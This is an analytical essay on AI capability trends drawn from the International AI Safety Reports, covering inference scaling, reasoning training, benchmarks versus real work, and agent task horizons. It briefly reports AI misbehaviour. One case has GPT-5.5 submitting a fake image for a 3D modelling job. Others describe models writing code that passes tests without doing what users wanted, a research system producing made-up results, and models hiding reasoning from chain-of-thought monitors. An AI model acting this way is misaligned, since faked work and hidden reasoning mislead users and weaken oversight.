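A model can also try a problem several times and submit the best attempt. Suppose it has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each try, the tries are independent, and a perfect checker recognises a correct answer. The chance that all ten tries fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the model solves the problem within ten tries about 97% of the time. With a 1% chance per try, it has about a 95% chance of solving the problem within 300 tries.

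Independence is a strong assumption. A model that scores 30% on a test may solve the same 30% of the questions every time and never solve the rest, in which case ten tries are no better than one.

The checker matters even more. If a program picks one of the ten attempts at random, the chance of success is still 30%. Suppose instead that it uses a checker that is usually right, accepting 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of every 100 attempts, the checker accepts 27 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 66% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. Harder problems require a better checker. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the same checker would accept about twenty wrong answers for every correct one.

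When there is no checker, a common substitute is to take the most common answer. This works if the wrong answers are scattered. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and no single wrong answer gets more than 5%, the right one will nearly always win with enough attempts. But if 40% of attempts make the same mistake, more attempts only make that wrong answer more likely to win. Voting is also hard to apply to an essay or a business plan, because no two attempts are the same.

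OpenAI's September 2024 figures for o1 show how much selecting among multiple attempts can raise a score. On AIME 2024, o1 scored 74% with a single attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring model picked from 1,000. OpenAI also used the 83% figure when comparing o1 with o3, so that comparison may not have been between single attempts.

In the 2025 Report, Bengio cited two studies that found performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the compute used at inference. This means each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. For o3 on ARC-AGI, it added a little over five points, so further gains become expensive very quickly.

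More steps in a single attempt don't always help either. ARC Prize found that the released o3 was wrong more often on the puzzles it spent longest on, presumably because they were harder. On puzzles that o3 solved at both its medium and high settings, the high setting mostly just used more tokens. At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles.

It was not clear at first which of these mechanisms explained the December results. In what he called speculation, Chollet suggested that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought while a second model judged which were promising, much as the program AlphaZero searches through moves in a board game. The equal length of the attempts fits a simpler explanation, in which o3 made many separate attempts and an answer was chosen from the results. DeepSeek's experience also counts against Chollet's suggestion. Its researchers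 tried an AlphaZero-style search and a model that scored individual steps, and reported that neither worked well enough to use.

### R1 and the cost of reasoning

DeepSeek released R1 nine days before the 2025 Report came out, and Bengio mentioned it in his late note as evidence that researchers were bringing down the cost of inference scaling. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about the same as o1 in DeepSeek's comparison. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1. The difference in running costs may have been smaller, since OpenAI may have had a large profit margin and DeepSeek a small one or none. But DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone with enough chips could run it and see roughly what it cost.

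The training was also cheap. In September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* that turning their base model, DeepSeek-V3, into R1 had cost about $294,000 in computing time. Training the base model had cost about $5.6 million. These figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips, so they understate the cost of starting a company like DeepSeek. But they show that a developer with a good base model could add strong reasoning for about 5% more compute.

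This low share helps explain why progress was so fast in 2025. A company could increase its reasoning training tenfold without adding much to its total costs. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that performance kept improving with more compute for reinforcement learning, and by then OpenAI had used about ten times as much as it had for o1. Such growth cannot go on for long. Starting from DeepSeek's figures, one tenfold increase would bring the cost of reasoning training to about half that of the base model, and a second would bring it to five times that of the base model. After that, reasoning training can grow only as fast as a company's total compute.

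Developers can also pass on reasoning skills by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The 2026 Report says that some researchers produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. It adds that distillation cannot advance the frontier, since it needs a better model to start from, but that it helps advanced capabilities spread, even from models whose weights are secret.

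Their account of DeepSeek, however, is partly wrong. They describe V3 as a smaller student of R1, fine-tuned for about $10,000, and write that DeepSeek did not report the cost of its pre-training. According to DeepSeek's papers, the two models are the same size, R1 was built on V3's base model, and V3's pre-training cost about $5.3 million. The $10,000 covers only V3's post-training, for which DeepSeek did use the outputs of an R1-type model. A policymaker who relied on the passage could easily conclude that a model as good as V3 costs only about $10,000 to train.

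### From a prompting trick to a main source of progress

The May 2024 Interim Report treated step-by-step reasoning mostly as a reason testers might underestimate a model. It also noted that post-training could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute, but its forecasts were about larger training runs.

After o1 appeared in 2024, Bengio called inference scaling a "potentially more effective" additional way to scale, which might allow further progress if larger training runs began to yield less. His best evidence was the scores on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4 got 33% in June 2023, GPT-4o 49% in May 2024 and o1-preview, an early version of o1, 70% that September. But he also reported that o1-preview's accuracy fell by 17.5% when researchers added obviously irrelevant sentences to simple word problems. Some of the researchers concluded that such models "cannot perform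 genuine logical reasoning", though Bengio noted that experts were divided on this.

The 2026 Report stated more definitely that improvements increasingly came from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. It added that more compute in initial training continued to help. By then reasoning models had become mainstream, and some had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

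Both halves of that judgment look right in December 2026. GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, yet o3 is far more capable, so most of the difference must come from what OpenAI did after pre-training. OpenAI's pre-training also improved a great deal during 2026, which readers would not have expected from the first half alone.

None of the editions estimated how much each source contributed. That would be hard because the sources depend on each other. Reinforcement learning works only on problems the model can solve at least some of the time, and a better base model increases the number of such problems.

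### Whether the training adds abilities or brings them out

If reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does occasionally, it may make rare successes common without adding new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave base models and their reasoning-trained versions the same problems and counted how many each solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

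The trained models did clearly better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given dozens or hundreds. As an invented example, suppose a trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, while its base model has a 5% chance per attempt on 80% of them and no chance on the rest. With one attempt, the trained model scores 60% and the base model 4%. They are level after about 27 attempts, and after a few hundred the base model has solved nearly all of its 80%. In this example, training has made the model much more reliable on the problems it can solve but reduced the number it can solve.

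A model can reach a correct number by luck if it has enough attempts, but Yue and colleagues read a sample of the base models' chains of thought and found at least one valid solution to many of the difficult problems. They also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, let a model solve problems that had been beyond it, which makes sense because the student model sees reasoning it would not have produced.

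Rulin Shao and colleagues found more surprising evidence for the same conclusion in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), when they trained a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out habits that the model already had. The effect largely disappeared with models from other families, which is a reason to be careful with the whole literature, because many experiments on reasoning training used Qwen models.

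The best evidence on the other side comes from longer training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt, and the gains were largest where the original had been weakest. But the original had already learned from R1's outputs, so this experiment does not show what reinforcement learning can do for an ordinary base model.

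Differences in the length of training help reconcile these results. In a short run on problems the model can already sometimes solve, reinforcement learning mostly makes good attempts more frequent. In a longer run, it can build on its own progress. Once a model reliably solves problems that it used to solve 5% of the time, it may begin to solve slightly harder ones 5% of the time, and those can become the next training problems. Most of the public experiments are too small to show how far this process can go. It seems very unlikely that repeatedly sampling a base model could have produced this year's mathematical proofs, though no one has tried.

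The distinction makes little difference to most users, because an ability that appears once in 500 attempts is useless to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. The distinction matters more for testing. If training mainly brings out abilities the model already has, a base model with public weights may contain skills that its developer never saw, and someone else could bring them out for a few hundred thousand dollars.

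### Beyond problems with checkable answers

The 2026 Report said that most of the evidence for reasoning techniques came from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagreed about whether the gains would spread to other fields. They may not, because no program can decide whether a legal argument is persuasive or a medical hypothesis is worth pursuing, which leaves the training without a reliable reward for such tasks. In a comparison OpenAI ran in 2024, people preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

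The gains could spread in two ways. First, habits learned in mathematics, such as checking one's work, might carry over to other subjects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 public models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. The version trained by reinforcement learning carried its gains over to other subjects fairly well, while the version trained to imitate written solutions often got worse at them. Transfer therefore seems possible, but it depends on the training method, and the controlled part of the study covered only a few models.

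The second way is to make answers in other subjects easier to check. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had a model grade answers against a checklist written for each question. For a medical question, the checklist might include naming the likely diagnosis and warning about a dangerous drug interaction. Models trained this way did considerably better on a test of health advice than models whose grader gave each answer only an overall mark.

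But a model that grades answers makes mistakes, and those mistakes are a bigger problem in training than in selecting answers. If the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers, training will gradually make the model better at producing the wrong answers that get accepted. Even programs that check code have this weakness, because a model can write code that passes the tests without doing what the user wanted. A checklist covers only what its writer thought of, so it suits routine medical advice better than a new scientific idea.

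The gains probably extend beyond mathematics and programming. It is much less clear that they are as large in other fields, partly because fields without a good way to check answers also lack good tests of progress.

### Reasoning that does not appear on the page

The 2025 and 2026 Reports described reasoning models as systems that improve by writing out their steps. That description is becoming less complete. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to.

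A model that answers immediately still does computation, so it may name someone's maternal grandmother without writing down who the mother is. Recent models can apparently do this with much longer problems. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pre-training.

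That finding weakens the distinction between pre-training, which supplies knowledge, and reasoning training, which teaches a model to use it. A better pre-trained model needs fewer written steps to solve the same problem, so some of the gains that seemed to come from inference scaling in 2025 may now come from pre-training. The number of tokens a model writes is also a less reliable measure of how much reasoning went into its answer.

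The change makes it harder to know what a model can do and how it does it. A written chain of thought was always an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer, but it helped researchers see whether the model had solved a problem, remembered the solution or found a loophole in the test. According to the institute, other methods cannot yet fully replace that record.

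## Test scores and performance in real work

Every edition of the reports found that AI's test scores had risen quickly, and warned that the scores make AI look more useful than it is. Good evidence supported both findings. The reports could not say precisely how large the gap between test scores and real usefulness was, or whether it was closing. Researchers have since measured AI's performance on real work much more carefully than anyone had by 2024.

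### The scores of 2024

The Interim Report illustrated recent progress with several tests, including MATH, MMLU and GPQA. MATH consists of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. Models did badly on it when it came out in 2021. Two years later GPT-4 scored 42.5%, and researchers then raised this to 84.3% by letting it write and run short programs and check its answers. The score nearly doubled without a new generation of model, so it depended as much on the set-up as on the model.

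Bengio noted that 84.3% was close to the score of expert human testers, but that comparison is weak. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who built the test, gave 20 of the problems to a few university students, who had an hour to solve them by hand. A three-time olympiad gold medallist got 18 right and made arithmetic errors on the other two. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics got 8 right. With so few problems, a score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 68% to 99%.

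Such thin human baselines are common. Bengio gave the example of ImageNet, a famous image-recognition test, where "human performance" was based on one graduate student's answers.

MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history. Models scored far below people on it in 2020 and close to them by 2024. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the leading models scored above 90%, which is about as high as the test can usefully measure. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, such as a wrong answer in the key. Someone who knew every subject perfectly might therefore score only about 94%, and a model that scored much higher would probably have memorised some of the wrong answers.

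GPQA has a better baseline. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of its questions correctly, while skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with half an hour per question and web access. Leading models had passed 80% by the 2026 Report. However, each question offers four answers to choose from, a format that rarely comes up in a chemist's job.

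The Interim Report gave two main reasons to distrust such scores, apart from the human baselines. One was that models partly rely on memorised patterns. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" may be unable to answer "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?", though a person who knew that fact could.

The other reason was contamination, which means that test questions and answers end up in the training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's problems without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a random 30% of the test. It will score about 72%, because it gets all of the memorised problems right and about 60% of the rest. Contamination is hard to rule out because developers train models on much of the internet and seldom publish the data.

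### The First Key Update

The First Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), came out in October 2025, nine months after the 2025 Report. Bengio wrote in the foreword that one publication a year was not enough because AI could change significantly within months or even weeks. The update covered only the areas that had changed most. Its main news on capabilities was that reasoning models had made large gains in mathematics, programming and science.

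For programming, Bengio and colleagues emphasised results on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs. The best models solved almost none of its problems at the start of 2024, about 40% late that year and over 60% by the time of the update. The last figure, from Epoch AI's data, was lower than the 69% OpenAI reported for o3 in April. Differences in the software around the model probably explain much of the gap.

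The same pages contain strong reasons for caution. Some models' output overlapped word for word with up to 35% of the text of SWE-bench problems, compared with 18% for similar tests, which suggests the models had memorised some of the text. On another programming test, designed to limit overlap with training data, the best reasoning model without outside tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Another study found that AI-written code ran at least three times slower than code written by people.

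In science, the evidence was mostly about how many researchers used AI. At least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 showed stylistic signs of AI, and in some disciplines 40% did. These figures show that scientists had help with their writing, but are little evidence of whether AI helped them discover anything. An independent evaluation of one autonomous research system found that its papers had shallow literature reviews, many failed experiments and some made-up results. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI was a useful research assistant but not yet an autonomous scientist, which was fair in October 2025. Since then, the fastest change has been in mathematics, where about half of new papers disclosed contributions from AI by late November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine.

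The update's most useful evidence was about ordinary office work, where the best AI agents still failed most of the time:

| Simulated work | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Customer service | under 40% |
| 175 tasks at a small software firm | 30% |
| Open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip | 12% |

Bengio and colleagues attributed the low rates partly to a lack of continuity. Unlike a new employee, the agents could not gradually learn how a firm works and whom to ask.

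The gap also looked larger than it was because the best exam scores in the update came from newer models than the customer-service results. The customer-service study first appeared in November 2024, before reasoning models were common, while the exam scores came from summer 2025 models. Researchers can test a new model on an exam within a day, but a realistic simulation of work takes months to build and publish.

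The update also discussed the dispute over whether models really reason. The best-known sceptical study was *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

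Critics replied that the models had to write out every move. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which would exceed the 64,000-token limit at even two tokens a move. Critics also noted that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. These flaws are serious, but they don't explain why the models already failed at about ten disks, which take only 1,023 moves. But a person would probably also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves, so the experiment is better evidence of unreliability over long sequences than of an inability to reason.

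### The olympiad gold medals

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day, and must write full proofs. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42.

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points, the threshold for a gold medal. About 11% of the 630 human contestants won gold. Both models worked within the official time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The olympiad's own markers graded Google DeepMind's answers. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers independently, and they agreed on every score. Both models failed on the sixth problem, which was the hardest for the students too.

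The conditions were much closer to those of the real contest than they had been the year before. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, but people first translated the problems into Lean, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

Bengio and colleagues called the conditions "competition-like", which is about right. Time limits mean little for a computer, which can work on many attempts in parallel, and neither company said how much compute it had used. Google DeepMind had also given its model some general hints on olympiad problems. Terence Tao warned at the time that small changes of this kind could take a contestant from no medal to gold.

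As a test, though, the olympiad avoids most of the flaws above. The problems were new, so no model could have memorised the answers, and the markers judged whole proofs. The human baseline was hundreds of well-prepared students. The olympiad was also a good guide to later progress, since within sixteen months AI was proving theorems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

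The 2026 Report described both models as specialised for mathematical problem-solving, but OpenAI had said that its model was a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not built for the olympiad. If OpenAI was right, the result gave more reason to expect progress in other subjects.

### Jagged capabilities

The 2026 Report used the term "evaluation gap" for the tendency of AI systems to do better in tests than in real conditions, and attributed the gap partly to their uneven, or "jagged", abilities. Its main examples of simple tasks that leading systems got wrong were counting objects in a picture, spatial reasoning, and recovering from a small mistake in a long workflow. It also mentioned that a pop-up advertisement on a website could derail an agent's whole task, and that in one study models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of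 those about Ethiopia.

Tests made for people mislead when an AI takes them because AI abilities are jagged. A medical exam doesn't check whether a student can count the chairs in a waiting room, because anyone who can pass it can also count chairs. Employers make many such assumptions when they read a job application. An AI system may pass the exam and still miscount the chairs, so its score supports a much narrower conclusion than a person's would.

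The claim that AI capabilities are "jagged" is almost impossible to refute, because the word applies to any system that is better at some things than others, including people. The 2026 Report's specific examples are more useful because readers can check whether they still hold.

The claim about long workflows is now too broad. Basic errors did not stop OpenAI's agents from working for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, or Claude from helping to write a proof of 17 million lines. But in both tasks, a program could detect every false step. In work without such a check, a model has to detect errors itself, and the studies of office and freelance work below suggest that models still often fail to.

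Reasoning about physical space has improved, but unevenly. A language model succeeded in about six out of ten attempts at controlling a simulated humanoid robot, a task that requires some spatial reasoning. But in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image for a 3D modelling job, and only someone who opened the 3D model and inspected its geometry could detect the fake.

The evidence is least clear on whether models still struggle to count objects. The studies behind that example tested models that are now at least a year old, and none of the results in this section measures counting directly. Because capabilities are jagged, improvement in mathematics doesn't show that the weakness has gone.

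The 2026 Report also listed mathematics and science problems that need novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. That claim no longer holds for mathematics, and neither does the similar claim from 2024.

### Programmers with and without AI

Both the First Key Update and the 2026 Report cited a randomised trial by METR as evidence that AI might not help experts at all. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

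Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. METR paid $150 an hour. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and when they used AI it was mostly Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor called Cursor. The researchers measured

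change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

| Source of estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken two hours without AI therefore took about two hours and 23 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%, so the slowdown is only just statistically significant, but the evidence against the programmers' own estimate is much stronger. They had used AI for months and still misjudged whether it was saving them time, which is a good reason to discount surveys in which people estimate their own productivity gains from AI.

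Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. For instance, the programmers knew their projects extremely well, so they needed less help, and the AI lacked much of what they knew. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and lost time reviewing and correcting the rest.

The First Key Update presented this result alongside large experiments at several companies, in which programmers with AI completed 26% more tasks. Differences between the studies help reconcile the results. Less experienced programmers gained most in the company experiments, while METR tested experts on code they already knew very well. Studies like the company experiments also often count changes to the code, and a programmer with AI may split the same work into more changes. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before randomly choosing which ones allowed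 AI.

The result was already out of date when the 2026 Report repeated it. Three weeks later, METR published results from a second experiment, which covered over 800 tasks from August 2025 onwards and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, they estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

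METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Many programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to join. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any single task had taken.

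Becker and colleagues argue that the bias is limited because only a minority of programmers and tasks are missing. But a minority of tasks can account for most of the time saved. Suppose a programmer has seven tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and three that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 74 hours to 20. If the programmer submits only the first seven, the experiment finds no effect.

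METR has since run a pilot, published in November 2026, in which everyone had the same task. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is strong evidence that newer models help more. However, the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI, and a task with a single number to improve suits AI unusually well.

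In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that AI assistants and agents both made programmers more productive, but that their firms' software output rose by less. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks each code change. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more code changes needed revision. The economists studied 300 million records of work at 718 firms, such as code changes and calendar entries. Because the firms had adopted AI at different times, they could compare what changed at firms that had just adopted it with what changed over the same period at firms that had not.

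Suppose a feature takes six days to write and four to review. If AI halves the writing time, the feature takes seven days instead of ten, or eight if the code needs more checking and the review takes five days. In the second case, the programmer writes the code twice as fast but the firm gets the feature only 20% sooner, which a test of the model alone would not show.

### Paid freelance projects

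The Remote Labor Index comes closer than most tests to measuring whether AI can do a job. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced it in October 2025 in a paper of the same name by Mazeika and colleagues. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in 23 fields such as architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports that the projects were worth over $144,000 in total and that the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and must deliver finished work. Human judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

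| Date | Best agent | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Out of 240 projects, the number that the best agent completed acceptably rose from 6 to 99 in just over a year.

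Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the instructions and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other models $50, because Fable 5 cost more per token. Fable 5 also attempted only 218 of the projects, because US export controls interrupted the evaluation. If it had failed all the others, its rate would have been 14.6%, well above the next model's 8.3%.

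The projects were worth about $600 each on average. A client could try an AI agent first and hire a freelancer only if the agent fails. At a 16.1% success rate, the client would save an average of $97 on freelancers but might spend up to $150 on the agent, and so could easily lose money. At 41.3%, the average saving on freelancers rises to $248. If Fable 5.2 costs about as much to run as Fable 5 did, trying AI first now makes sense for an average project, as long as the client can tell good work from bad at little cost.

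That condition is hard to meet. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges in place of people, the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. Judging a building design requires opening it in the right software and looking at it as a client would, and AI was no better at that than at producing the design.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

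The same two organisations built Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,500 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. The First Key Update reported a best score of 26% for August 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic.

The improvement is very large, though this rise probably overstates it a little. The test's makers had kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, so the first scores were low by design. The early models also had no tools. Some of the test's own answers are wrong too, including about 30% of those in chemistry and biology, according to a 2025 estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse. The makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October.

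Whether the exam has pulled further ahead of real work depends on how one measures the gap:

| Measure | Autumn 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Humanity's Last Exam | 26% | 74.2% |
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% |
| Difference in percentage points | 23.5 | 32.9 |
| Exam score divided by work score | 10.4 | 1.8 |

The difference in points has grown, but the ratio is more informative. Scores near zero can't differ by many points, so the gap was bound to look small while agents could do almost no freelance work. A model that answered a quarter of the exam questions correctly used to complete one project in forty. The best model's project completion rate is now more than half its exam score. The work score passed 26% between July and November 2026, roughly a year after the exam score reached that level.

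Results from other kinds of work are less encouraging. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI who was also in the 2026 Report's writing group, tried in February to hand over his own tasks to AI, which failed at all of them. Epoch AI then turned the idea into a regular test, using tasks its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models in a later round, including the successors to those two, reached the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

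The two results are consistent because work can earn most of the partial credit and still be unacceptable. A report with clear charts, good sources and a wrong central number would meet most of the requirements, but nobody could publish it. This also makes it hard to compare tests of professional work. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scores 75.5% on tasks in investment banking, law and consulting that take a professional several hours. That is nearly twice the best score on the Remote Labor Index, although both are meant to represent valuable work. Mercor built its tasks to test AI, whereas the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index already existed as jobs, with whatever unclear instructions and awkward files the clients had supplied.

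The gap between test scores and performance in real work has narrowed a great deal since the First Key Update, especially for self-contained projects, but it remains wide for jobs that depend on knowing an organisation. Part of the gap may be permanent. Hong and colleagues note that people build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Work that is hard to grade is harder to train for and more expensive to test, so test scores will probably keep improving before performance in real work does.

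## AI agents and the length of tasks they can finish

An AI agent works towards a goal through several steps with little human involvement. It might search the web for advice, change a program, run it and try again when it crashes. Long tasks are harder than short ones because the agent has to notice its early mistakes and recover from them. One way to track progress is therefore to measure how long a task can be before agents usually fail. The International AI Safety Reports described this limit without a figure in 2024, but by 2026 they gave it in minutes.

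### From "simple tasks" to half an hour

The Interim Report (section 4.4.1) said that agents could do many simple tasks on their own but were particularly unreliable on tasks with many steps. But they were improving fast. Within a few months, their accuracy had risen 2.2-fold on a test of general problem-solving and 7.1-fold on a test of software engineering, compared with strong earlier results that used GPT-4.

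Large multiples are easy to get from a low starting point. An agent whose success rate rises from 2% to 14% has improved sevenfold but still fails about six times out of seven. The verdict was also hard to check because it didn't define a simple task. In later measurements, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that took a person about three and a half minutes, so Bengio's description was right.

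The 2025 Report, which had better evidence than its predecessor, said that most agents were not yet reliable enough for widespread use. In one study, the best agents completed nearly 40% of 77 tasks, which ranged from exploiting a basic flaw in a website to training a machine-learning model. People given 30 minutes for each task completed about as many. OpenAI's o1 also made some progress on two of seven hard problems in AI research but fully solved neither.

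The 2026 Report said that agents could "reliably" complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. It still listed multi-day projects among the things AI could not do independently. But companies were using agents much more than a year before, so the 2025 assessment was becoming outdated.

### How METR measures the length of a task

The half-hour figure comes from a method that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed at METR. They measured the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. Their 170 tasks ranged from a second to 30 hours, for example:

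| Time a person needs | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Choose which of four files is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster |

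To get these times, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They made over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person took 30 minutes and another took two hours, the length is one hour. METR had no such times for 21 tasks, so it estimated their lengths.

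Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. The researchers described this decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t))).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply p falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half, so the fitted value of h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

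For GPT-5, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. The 2026 Report appears to use the same estimate when it says that the best systems managed a 50% success rate on tasks of just over two hours and an 80% rate on tasks of 25 minutes. An 80% chance requires β × log₂(h/t) to equal ln 4, or 1.39. Since 137 minutes is 2.45 doublings of 25 minutes, β is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.57. The curve then gives GPT-5's chance of success at any length:

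| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 50% and 80% horizons are far apart because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Halving the length of a task from 137 minutes to 68 raises the chance of success only from 50% to 64%, so it takes several halvings to reach 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The first row of the table is only an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

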